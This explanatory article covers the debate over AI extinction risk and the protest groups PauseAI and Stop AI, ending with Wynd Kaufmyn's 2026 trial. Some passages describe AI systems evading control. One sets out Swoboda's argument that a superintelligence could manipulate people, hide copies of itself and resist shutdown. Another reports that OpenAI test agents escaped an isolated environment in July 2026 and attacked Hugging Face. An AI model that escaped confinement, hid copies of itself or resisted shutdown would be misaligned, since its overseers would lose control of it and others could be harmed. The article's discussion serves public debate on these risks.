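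Other critics suspect that the warnings are meant to shape the law. Andrew Ng, who had once compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, said in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction so that governments would pass rules damaging to open-source rivals. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for the same purpose. LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, also had an interest in the argument, because it gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules.

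Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. They add that OpenAI's whistleblowers accused it in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which a company trying to advertise its own dangers would be unlikely to do. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the California bill, the most prominent American attempt to turn fear of catastrophe into law. Their opposition is further evidence against the idea of a plan, but a company might oppose that bill and still welcome milder rules that it had helped to write.

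Many of the people giving the warnings had little to gain from them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to criticise the industry freely, and most of Grace's respondents had no AI company to promote. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He said executives sounded sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private. Mary Phuong, who still worked at Google DeepMind, invited viewers of an interview to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her salary.

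Suspicion about a speaker's motives is reasonable when the speaker is an executive. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that financial interests distort the whole debate about AI's future, and money can lead people to dismiss a danger as easily as to exaggerate it. A speaker's motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show whether the claim is true.

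### Whether superintelligence is near, or even possible

LeCun's main objection is technical. He argues that language models lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan properly, and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. In 2024 he said that researchers needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently worked out how to control one smarter than people.

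The psychologist Gary Marcus also thinks that language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI on their own, but he still wanted developers to slow down and signed the pause letter in 2023. He feared the damage that unreliable systems could do once companies had connected them to everything.

Researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. The forecast for every *occupation* was still much later, at 2098, and Grace's team has never found a good explanation for the gap.

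Opinion remained divided in 2026. In early October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough, which is close to LeCun's view. He expects human-level machines eventually and is developing a different way to build them. If he succeeds, people will still have to control those machines, a problem he and Russell disagreed about long before ChatGPT.

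Another objection is that "superintelligence" is not a coherent concept. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, and a system may be very good at one and very bad at another, as current models are. This is a good reason to distrust any single scale that ranks lizards, people and machines by intelligence. It weakens the extinction argument less, because that argument requires only that a system surpass people in the particular abilities that would let it escape their control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

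Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would disregard human values, including the belief that killing everyone is wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a similar objection. Russell replied to Brooks that a system may understand what people value without sharing those values, and this reply also applies to Mitchell's objection.

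Researchers also disagree about how quickly a superintelligence could follow from AGI. In 2023 the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing its own research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within 30 years. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them still split over whether such an intelligence explosion could happen.

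### Chances to intervene

Some critics accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023, much as Butler had about machines in 1863, that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep people alive. That dependence would end only if the economy were fully automated, and people would have many chances to turn back before then.

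Swoboda and colleagues find these later opportunities unconvincing. They argue that a system much cleverer than people could persuade them to help it, make money on financial markets, hide copies of itself and prepare for any attempt to switch it off. These abilities come from the definition of superintelligence, so the reply works if such a system exists, but it will not persuade somebody who doubts that any machine could have all of them at once.

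They think, as PauseAI and Stop AI do, that the best opportunity comes before anyone builds such a system. But developers would have to recognise that their next model was dangerous, and new abilities have often surprised them. Every competitor would then have to stop too. No laboratory stopped in 2023, when it would have given up much less by doing so than it would later.

A related view is that human failings are the real problem, because careless designers, reckless users and weak regulators could do great harm even with ordinary AI. On this view, governments should address those failings and treat superintelligence as fiction. Swoboda and colleagues agree that addressing these failings would reduce many dangers. But they point out that handing too much power to a machine is also a human failing, and that people need to study the extreme cases to know which failings matter most.

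### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader alternative in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and organisations must then rearrange their work around those products, as factories did before they gained much from electric motors. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, rules and caution slow the process further.

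Slow adoption matters to the extinction argument because an AI system would need power as well as ability to cause extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips depends on somebody giving a machine control over important things before it has proved reliable on unimportant ones. They expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They would rather prepare society to withstand accidents and attacks than keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because they fear that restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

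This account explains why impressive models have often changed workplaces slowly. It explains less well what happens inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is ready. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The attack did not depend on other organizations adopting the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people discovered and contained the attack, which is the kind of resilience they recommend.

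Later in 2025 they clarified that "normal" in their essay did not mean trivial or predictable. That November they published a list of shared beliefs with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that can end in human extinction. Both sides agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AGI in the strongest sense would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They disagree mostly about whether it will arrive soon.

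Jedlička objects for a different reason to stories of AI catastrophe, especially those in which people lose power gradually. He says they portray society as a passive onlooker, although disruptive machines have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites onwards. The protests against AI are evidence for his point, though he does not think they are large enough yet to stop the spread of AI.

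### Where researchers stood in autumn 2026

Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate, although "nobody knows how to estimate it". He thought AI could design viruses, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or cause chaos just by talking to people. He has long argued that digital minds have an advantage over human ones because thousands of copies of a model can share at once whatever any of them learns.

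Bengio worries most about AI systems that act in the world as well as answer questions. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries and now thinks it may take a few years. In March 2026 he told Canadian members of parliament that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Russell still bases his case on the difficulty of specifying goals. In 2023, 54% of respondents to Grace's survey called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, though most did not think that working on it was more valuable at that time than working on other problems.

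Several people who work or have worked at the leading companies gave estimates that autumn.

| Researcher | Estimate of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google | 10%, as "not unreasonable" | A decade | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | A decade | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None stated | None stated |
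| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects the figures from Hubinger, Irving and Williams and points out that they rest on different assumptions. Estimates differ even more when converted to annual risk. Spread evenly over the period each covers, Hinton's 10% is about 1% a year, while Williams's 70% is about 33% a year. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful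 risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

These people are not representative of their colleagues. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says that Palisade found its speakers through personal contacts and admitted that safety teams were overrepresented. Grace's latest survey is far more representative, but her respondents answered it in December 2024, long before the incidents of summer 2026.

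In the more recent but much weaker Cybernews poll, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the biggest dangers came from how people would use it.

Researchers who fear AI do not all want it to slow down. In 2023 Grace's team asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 39% chose a faster one, and the rest preferred the current speed. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40% said that development of the most advanced systems should slow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of surveyed researchers favoured slowing or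 stopping development. That figure may come from the same poll, with those who wanted a complete stop included. The Grace and Cybernews results cannot establish that researchers moved towards the protesters' demands, because the questions differed and the Cybernews sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it had been chosen at random.

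## Pause or ban, and whether protest helps, 2024–2025

Protesters against AI in 2024 agreed that companies should stop building more capable systems, but they disagreed about whether anyone should ever build AGI. They soon also disagreed about whether to break the law to prevent it.

Both camps protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco on the evening of 12 February 2024, as staff were leaving work. PauseAI and a smaller group called No AGI organised the protest, which drew "dozens" of people, according to VentureBeat. The protesters objected to OpenAI's plan to build AGI and to its work for the military. OpenAI had deleted a rule against using its models for "military and warfare" on 10 January, and TIME reported a week later that the Pentagon was becoming a client.

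Working for the Pentagon does not make an AI system more likely to escape human control, but the organisers treated both complaints as questions of trust. In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2024) argued that nobody could trust a company whose safety limits "can be revised out of convenience". Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, gave VentureBeat another example. Sam Altman had boasted in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, but when it fired him that November, he returned within days. These are good reasons to doubt a company's promises, though they don't show that AGI would be dangerous.

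Elmore wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe". Sam Kirchner, the head of No AGI, thought nobody should build it at all. He feared that a machine able to do everything would leave people without work, and so without much of what gives their lives meaning. Solving alignment would meet Elmore's demand but would not remove this "psychological threat", as Kirchner called it. He wanted researchers to study whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, instead of AGI.

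On 13 May 2024, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). The previous October, they had planned events in six. The crowds were still small, with about 20 people outside the British government's technology department in London. The protesters wanted governments to freeze the development of new frontier models until companies let others test them thoroughly. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told TIME that ChatGPT had reduced demand for her work, but that she was protesting mainly because of what future systems might do. In San Francisco, protesters carried signs urging OpenAI's engineers to quit. OpenAI announced a more advanced model the same day, KQED reported.

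The protesters had chosen the date because governments were about to meet again, on 21 and 22 May, at a partly online summit co-hosted by South Korea and Britain. PauseAI wanted the summit's main aim to be creating an international AI safety agency, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models*, but the summit did not create one. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* calls the meeting a "mini summit" that kept up the momentum of Bletchley. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. That resembles a pause, except that each company would set its own limit and decide whether it had reached it.

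### The split over breaking the law

Kirchner had met Guido Reichstadter through PauseAI. According to Morgan, they bonded over direct action, which is protest, such as a blockade, that physically obstructs its target and often breaks the law. Reichstadter had already taken direct action in 2022, when he climbed a bridge in Washington, D.C., and chained himself to a security fence to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

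PauseAI forbids such tactics. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore said of the two men, "I kicked them out." PauseAI US later explained, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that its leaders would not let the men chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and stop people leaving. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain non-violent and obey the law.

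The two men founded Stop AI in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces the group to the "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Stop AI also described itself as non-violent, so the two sides disagreed about breaking the law, not about violence. From October 2024 its members blocked OpenAI's entrances, and police repeatedly arrested them.

Elmore's explanation that they split over tactics is plausible, because the organisers had already disagreed about a ban in February and still protested together. Afterwards the groups' demands moved further apart. By 2025 Stop AI wanted the American government to "shut down OpenAI" and close every other company building AGI, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. Stop AI also quarrelled with people who shared its fear. Transformer reports that one protester climbed on stage at an effective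 altruism conference in February 2025 to insult a speaker with ties to Anthropic, and that another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio in April.

### From the pavement to a treaty

A third group, ControlAI, briefs politicians directly rather than holding demonstrations, and has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction. PauseAI's leaders welcome this work but doubt it is enough. At a conference they held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support.

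Maxime Fournes, who worked in quantitative finance before he led PauseAI, compares politicians who keep their concern about extinction private to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everybody else does can blame the market and keep his clients, but one who loses money alone can't, so few managers take an unusual position even when they think it is right. PauseAI believes that letters, meetings and protests can make concern about extinction look normal, so that politicians who privately agree feel safe saying so publicly.

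PauseAI's leaders expect governments to adopt stricter rules one after another until holding out puts a country at a disadvantage. They think some shocking event will then briefly make a treaty possible, provided experts have drafted one and an organised movement is ready to press for it. PauseAI sees its own job as supplying the voters and the organisation, and leaves most of the drafting to policy groups. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, across more than 15 countries.

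The weakest step in this plan is getting from sympathetic governments to a treaty. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, and the international PauseAI organisation works in neither. PauseAI US, which covers America, is a separate body with its own leaders. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia argues that countries on good terms with both powers can put pressure on them. He first put the chance of a treaty at about 15%. Recent events have made him more hopeful, but he still thinks it is well below 50%.

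Stop AI hoped to get results sooner. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post by one of its organisers, claims that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly blocking the entrances to offices and data centres. The organiser's own, more modest view was that barricades would be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention, and that many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies need. According to The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the group hoped to rally 3.5% of Americans, or about 12 million people.

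That percentage comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, which nearly always succeeded once 3.5% of the population took an active part. Each of those campaigns opposed one government, whereas a ban on AGI would have to hold in every country able to build it. But Stop AI's plan would probably fail earlier, when the group tried to turn attention into mass participation. Blocking a door can get on the news without persuading anyone to join, and each arrest removes one of the few people willing to do it. The blockade itself does little damage to a company whose staff can work elsewhere and whose computers are in other buildings.

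### Objections from people who share the fear

Some of the movement's sharpest critics share its fear of extinction. Matrice, a commenter on a forum for effective altruists, accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without understanding why it worked. Matrice argued that without the kind of scientific consensus climate protesters could point to, people who block an AI company's office look like caricatures of doomsayers, as Extinction Rebellion would have in the mid-nineteenth century.

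Other commenters thought the late 1980s were a fairer comparison. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun, years before most governments acted. According to one reply, Elmore's side of the argument is that a consensus forms partly because people act as if the issue matters and resist industry's attempts to obscure it.

Matrice is right that the evidence differs, because Hansen had measurements of rising temperatures and researchers who fear a superintelligence have no such system to measure. But whether protesters should wait for a consensus depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is a few years away, a consensus may come too late. If it is decades away, warnings of imminent death will discredit the people giving them long before anyone needs to listen, and Matrice thought this loss of credibility would itself make extinction more likely.

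One of Matrice's opponents was willing to risk the embarrassment because, he said, people would be alive to mock him only if things had gone well. He also argued that no other industry could expose the public to even a 1% chance of death. Matrice answered, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that the 1% was a guess, unlike the measured rates that regulators use in other industries.

A separate objection to alliances with artists was that limiting the size of new models would do little for an illustrator whose pictures a company has copied, and banning image generators would do nothing to prevent extinction. Matrice feared that a coalition might even help the largest companies, which can afford to pay for copyrighted material, while independent researchers depend on free collections of data. But a campaigner who had met the head of an association of Australian voice actors said they agreed about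 many things, including the need for a national AI safety institute.

The movement attracts people with other priorities. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances, though he said the group still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians. One participant in the London march of February 2026 complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI's leaders think that public anger about AI will grow whatever they do, and that it is better to have an organisation ready to direct it towards the gravest danger.

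### Whether a pause could backfire

Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit AI group EleutherAI, argued in September 2023 that a pause would probably make AI more dangerous, partly because chips would keep improving in the meantime. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same money would buy eight times as much after a six-year pause. Developers could then jump straight to a model eight times larger, without building the intermediate ones that might have revealed a problem while it was still small.

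PauseAI's proposal partly addresses this because its international agency would license large training runs and could raise the limit gradually. That works only if governments keep the agency after the pause ends. Belrose also argued that alignment researchers learn by studying real systems. Under a pause, they could still study existing models, but not behaviour that appears only in more capable ones. She also expected development to move to less careful countries, which is a strong objection to a pause in one country but a weaker one to a treaty that covers them all.

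Other critics worry that AI companies, which have far more political experience than the campaigners, could end up controlling the movement. The companies might create an association to regulate themselves, persuade governments to exempt their own "alignment research", and use the new rules against everyone else. The critics compare this to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the American government set up to protect the public from railway companies, but which the railways may have used to suppress competition.

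One commenter replied that even this would leave fewer companies racing each other. PauseAI's leaders take the danger of a takeover more seriously. They say that a single clear demand makes a watered-down version easier to recognise, and that volunteers who have seen companies make false environmental claims know what to look for. The objection also applies to lobbying by experts, so it is a reason to prefer quiet negotiation only if public campaigns are easier to take over, which some critics believe but have not shown.

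### The campaign against genetically modified crops

In 2023 a researcher on a summer programme about existential risk studied Europe's campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s to find out whether protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. The researcher surveyed six historians and spent 70 to 80 hours on the campaign's history, but only about ten more on what it might mean for AI. The researcher acknowledged having taken part in several AI protests. Alistair Stewart, who organised PauseAI's first protest in London, commented on the study.

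European governments had seemed unlikely to stop GM crops, which powerful companies expected to be very profitable. Then between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries imposed their own bans from 1997. Friends of the Earth and others pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients, and the major chains had done so by spring 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which in practice stopped approvals across the European Union.

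The researcher compared the conditions behind this victory with those facing AI protesters in 2023.

| Condition | GM crops in Europe | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Already high in many countries | Widespread, but lower than for several other dangers |
| Attention for small protests | Stunts by a few people made the news | A small protest during Altman's visit to London did too |
| Allies in power | Green parties were in several governments | No governing party supported a pause |
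| A shocking event | Mad cow disease and a cloned sheep | None so far |
| Pressure from customers | Supermarkets feared losing shoppers | Developers accepted losses and gave many models away |
| Separate places to win | One country could ban the crops | EU law was becoming uniform, and American companies could move to another state |
| Strategic value | Little | The United States and China were competing |

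Public worry and media attention carried over fairly well, but the researcher thought the lack of political allies outweighed them and that a pause would be hard to win soon. A separate survey of 120 experts on protest supports this emphasis on political allies, since 67% considered a sympathetic government at least quite important to a movement's success.

Some of these judgements soon became outdated. The researcher believed that biotechnology companies had lobbied harder than AI companies were, when investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion. By May 2024 they valued it at more than $80 billion. Shocking events are also less predictable than the table suggests. Neither mad cow disease nor the cloned sheep had any logical connection with GM food, yet both made people more suspicious of it. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 were much closer to what protesters had warned about.

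A reader objected that most plant scientists consider GM crops safe and that Europe was wrong to restrict them. The researcher agreed that Europe had over-regulated. The case is therefore evidence about how protesters can win, but it doesn't support their claims about danger.

The researcher advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, such as company heads continuing work that they admit might kill everyone. Campaigners against GM crops had made a villain of the seed company Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". The researcher also recommended alliances with artists, which Matrice opposed, and warned against sabotaging the supply of chips. Blocking the door of an AI company might work, as blocking ships full of GM crops had, but it might also alienate safety researchers inside the company. The earlier campaigners did not have this problem because they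 had no allies at Monsanto.

### Other technologies that governments restrained

The same researcher also looked briefly at other technologies that people had protested against, partly to answer Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had argued that attempts to contain technologies as widely useful as AI almost always fail in the long run. The researcher replied that even a short delay could matter, and that electricity and the printing press were poor comparisons because they were developed by individual inventors rather than by rich companies competing while rival governments watched.

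For each case, the researcher estimated how much protest had raised the probability of the outcome. For example, if governments had a 60% chance of acting with protests and a 40% chance without them, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
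| Europe's halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Stricter international limits on those chemicals | 1–10 |

These figures are one person's guesses, and all except the one for GM crops are based on only a few hours of reading, so the exact numbers mean little. The pattern is more informative. Protesters seem to have had much more influence on national decisions and on a single university than on treaties, which is discouraging for PauseAI because it needs a treaty.

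The researcher also chose cases in which protest might have helped to restrain a technology and left out movements that failed, so the collection cannot show how often protesters succeed. It is still good evidence against the claim that governments never give up a profitable or strategically useful technology.

### Whether militants help moderates

When Stop AI's members block a door, they may change how people see PauseAI. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's militant groups help or harm its moderate ones. In two online experiments published in 2022, one about animal rights and one about the climate, the sociologist Brent Simpson and his colleagues found that people who read about a group with radical tactics saw the movement's moderate group as less extreme and supported it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

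Social Change Lab, a British research group, found something similar outside the laboratory. It polled the public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022, and support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose slightly. Other events that month could have contributed to such a small change. Research on disruptive protest in general is mixed. Some studies find that it reduces support for a movement, and Social Change Lab's own review found that violent protest is less effective than non-violent protest.

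Both positive results involve causes most people had already heard of, and they measure support for a moderate group, not changes in the law. If the effect applies to AI, Stop AI's blockades could have helped PauseAI more than its demand for a ban did, since the experiments found no benefit from extreme demands.

PauseAI's leaders accept that radical activists can widen the range of ideas people will discuss, but they refuse to work with anyone they expect to encourage violence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes a peaceful movement whose members act in good faith. The contrast with radical groups can help PauseAI only if the public can tell them apart, which journalists do not always make easy. After an attack on Sam Altman in 2026, Fortune's headline grouped PauseAI and Stop AI together as "the anti-AI groups facing questions".

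## Blockades, hunger strikes, a trial and violence, October 2024 to summer 2026

Between October 2024 and February 2025, members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, a tactic that PauseAI forbids. In 2024 three of them chained themselves to the doors to keep employees from getting to work, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). Stop AI was tiny, and most of its members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland.

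One of these protests, on 22 February 2025, led to a criminal conviction. The San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, gives the prosecution's account. Protesters chained and padlocked the front door and sat down in front of it, and OpenAI called the police. Officers told them they were on private property but could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, so the officers cut the chain and cited them. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

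Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, had prepared his legal defence before he locked the door. He told the people there that they had "the right of necessity" to take non-violent action against an imminent threat to their lives. Police detained him and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

### Two hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside the offices of Miami-Dade County's mayor over climate change. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" at once and repair the harm they had done. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he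 also wanted Dario Amodei, the company's head, to meet him, acknowledge the danger to human existence and call for an end to the technology's development.

A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He made a smaller demand, that Demis Hassabis publicly promise a conditional pause, and later repeated it at much larger marches.

Morgan (2026) reports that neither company responded, although the strikes got coverage in Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge. Reichstadter ended his strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down".

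A hunger strike puts pressure on a company only if its leaders feel responsible for the striker or fear that the public will blame them. It shows that the striker is sincere, which helps when critics suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, but it does not show that the striker is right about AI. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for AI systems. The outcome depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and people could trace it to somebody. British students, for example, forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. The extinction that the hunger strikers feared has no victims yet, so Anthropic and DeepMind could ignore them without having to explain a harm to anyone in particular.

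### The subpoena

In November 2025 Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, were awaiting trial over the blockades, and their lawyers wanted Sam Altman as a witness. An investigator from the defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and handed Altman a subpoena, an order to give evidence in court. Altman was there to talk with Steve Kerr, coach of the Golden State Warriors basketball team.

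The three defendants readily admitted they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They told KQED they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI said the trial would be the first time a jury of ordinary people was asked about the threat of extinction from AI.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to cancel the subpoena. On 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena. Kaufmyn said her lawyers hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed a defence of necessity. She thought Altman's words would help her, since he had once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us".

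### What a necessity defence has to prove

The necessity defence excuses an illegal act committed to prevent a greater harm. The classic example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. California's standard jury instruction lists six things and requires the defendant to prove that each is more likely true than not.

| What the defendant must prove | In Kaufmyn's favour | Against her |
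|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm | No harm is greater than extinction | The danger came from systems that nobody had yet built |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Nearly two years of letters and protests had not produced a pause | The police had offered her the sidewalk |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | A locked door is trivial beside extinction | A chained door can trap people in a fire |
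| She really believed the act was necessary | She was willing to go to jail | The defendants also valued the blockades for the publicity |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Many AI researchers take the danger seriously | Somebody can fear AI without thinking that a locked door will stop it |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | She was not building AI | Nothing obvious |

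Kaufmyn might not have had to prove that extinction was more likely than not. A neighbour who breaks down a door because of a one-in-ten chance that a child is choking inside probably faces an emergency. So the surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10% do not rule out the defence on their own.

Timing is a bigger problem. In November 2025 Kaufmyn said she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Few people give such a short estimate, and even one year is a long time compared with a blizzard. Her best answer is that what makes something an emergency is how soon the last chance to act will pass, which can be well before the harm. People in a boat drifting towards a waterfall have to row while they can still reach the bank. Reichstadter made a similar argument about a cliff, saying that "no one knows how close that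 edge is".

But if nobody knows where the edge is, the argument would excuse a blockade on any day, and requiring an "emergency" would rule out almost nothing. To meet that requirement, the defendants needed a reason they had to act that weekend. In the remarks that KQED quotes from the blockade, Reichstadter called the threat imminent without pointing to anything OpenAI was about to do.

The requirement of no adequate legal alternative is at least as hard to meet. PauseAI was already lobbying politicians and protesting legally over the same danger. After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was turning from company executives to San Francisco's city legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The defence could reply that these alternatives are too slow to be adequate. A federal appeals court rejected much the same argument in the early 1990s in *United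 States v. Schoon*, a case about protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. The court held that people always have a legal alternative when Congress could remedy the harm, even if Congress is unlikely to do so. California's courts do not have to follow that ruling, but its reasoning closely fits the AI protests, since every protest group wants governments to act.

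It is also unclear how locking a door would prevent extinction. Chaining an empty office stops little work, and even shutting the whole company for a day would only delay the danger by a day unless somebody used the time to reduce it. Reichstadter's account, that the blockades "have gotten attention around the world" and that attention could lead to a ban, is more plausible. But it weakens the legal case, because the harm would then depend on what politicians and voters decided later, and the protesters could have addressed them from the sidewalk. They would probably have received less attention there, which activists may reasonably care about, but that does not make breaking the law necessary in the sense the instruction requires.

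### The verdict on Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn stood trial alone. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defense and less if he did not.

News reports do not make clear whether Judge Michael Begert told the jury that it could acquit her on this ground. The jury heard the computer scientist Stuart Russell testify for the defence. According to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*, he spoke about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. An Israeli report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), says that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests that the jurors considered the question. But a reporter might describe any guilty verdict that way, and a judge can admit expert evidence for other reasons, such as explaining a defendant's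 intentions.

Russell could say less in another trial that spring, Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge in Oakland ruled that he could not discuss extinction or catastrophe when he testified for Musk, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced Kaufmyn's conviction on 9 June 2026. The jury had found her guilty of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The statute uses the word "riot", but nobody reported violence at the blockade. Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan attributed the dismissal to "first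 amendment issues", meaning the constitutional protection of free speech and assembly.

Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she received 14 days and would serve seven, because each day in custody counted as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn told about 20 supporters outside City Hall that the verdict, after Russell's testimony, had left her "disappointed in humans".

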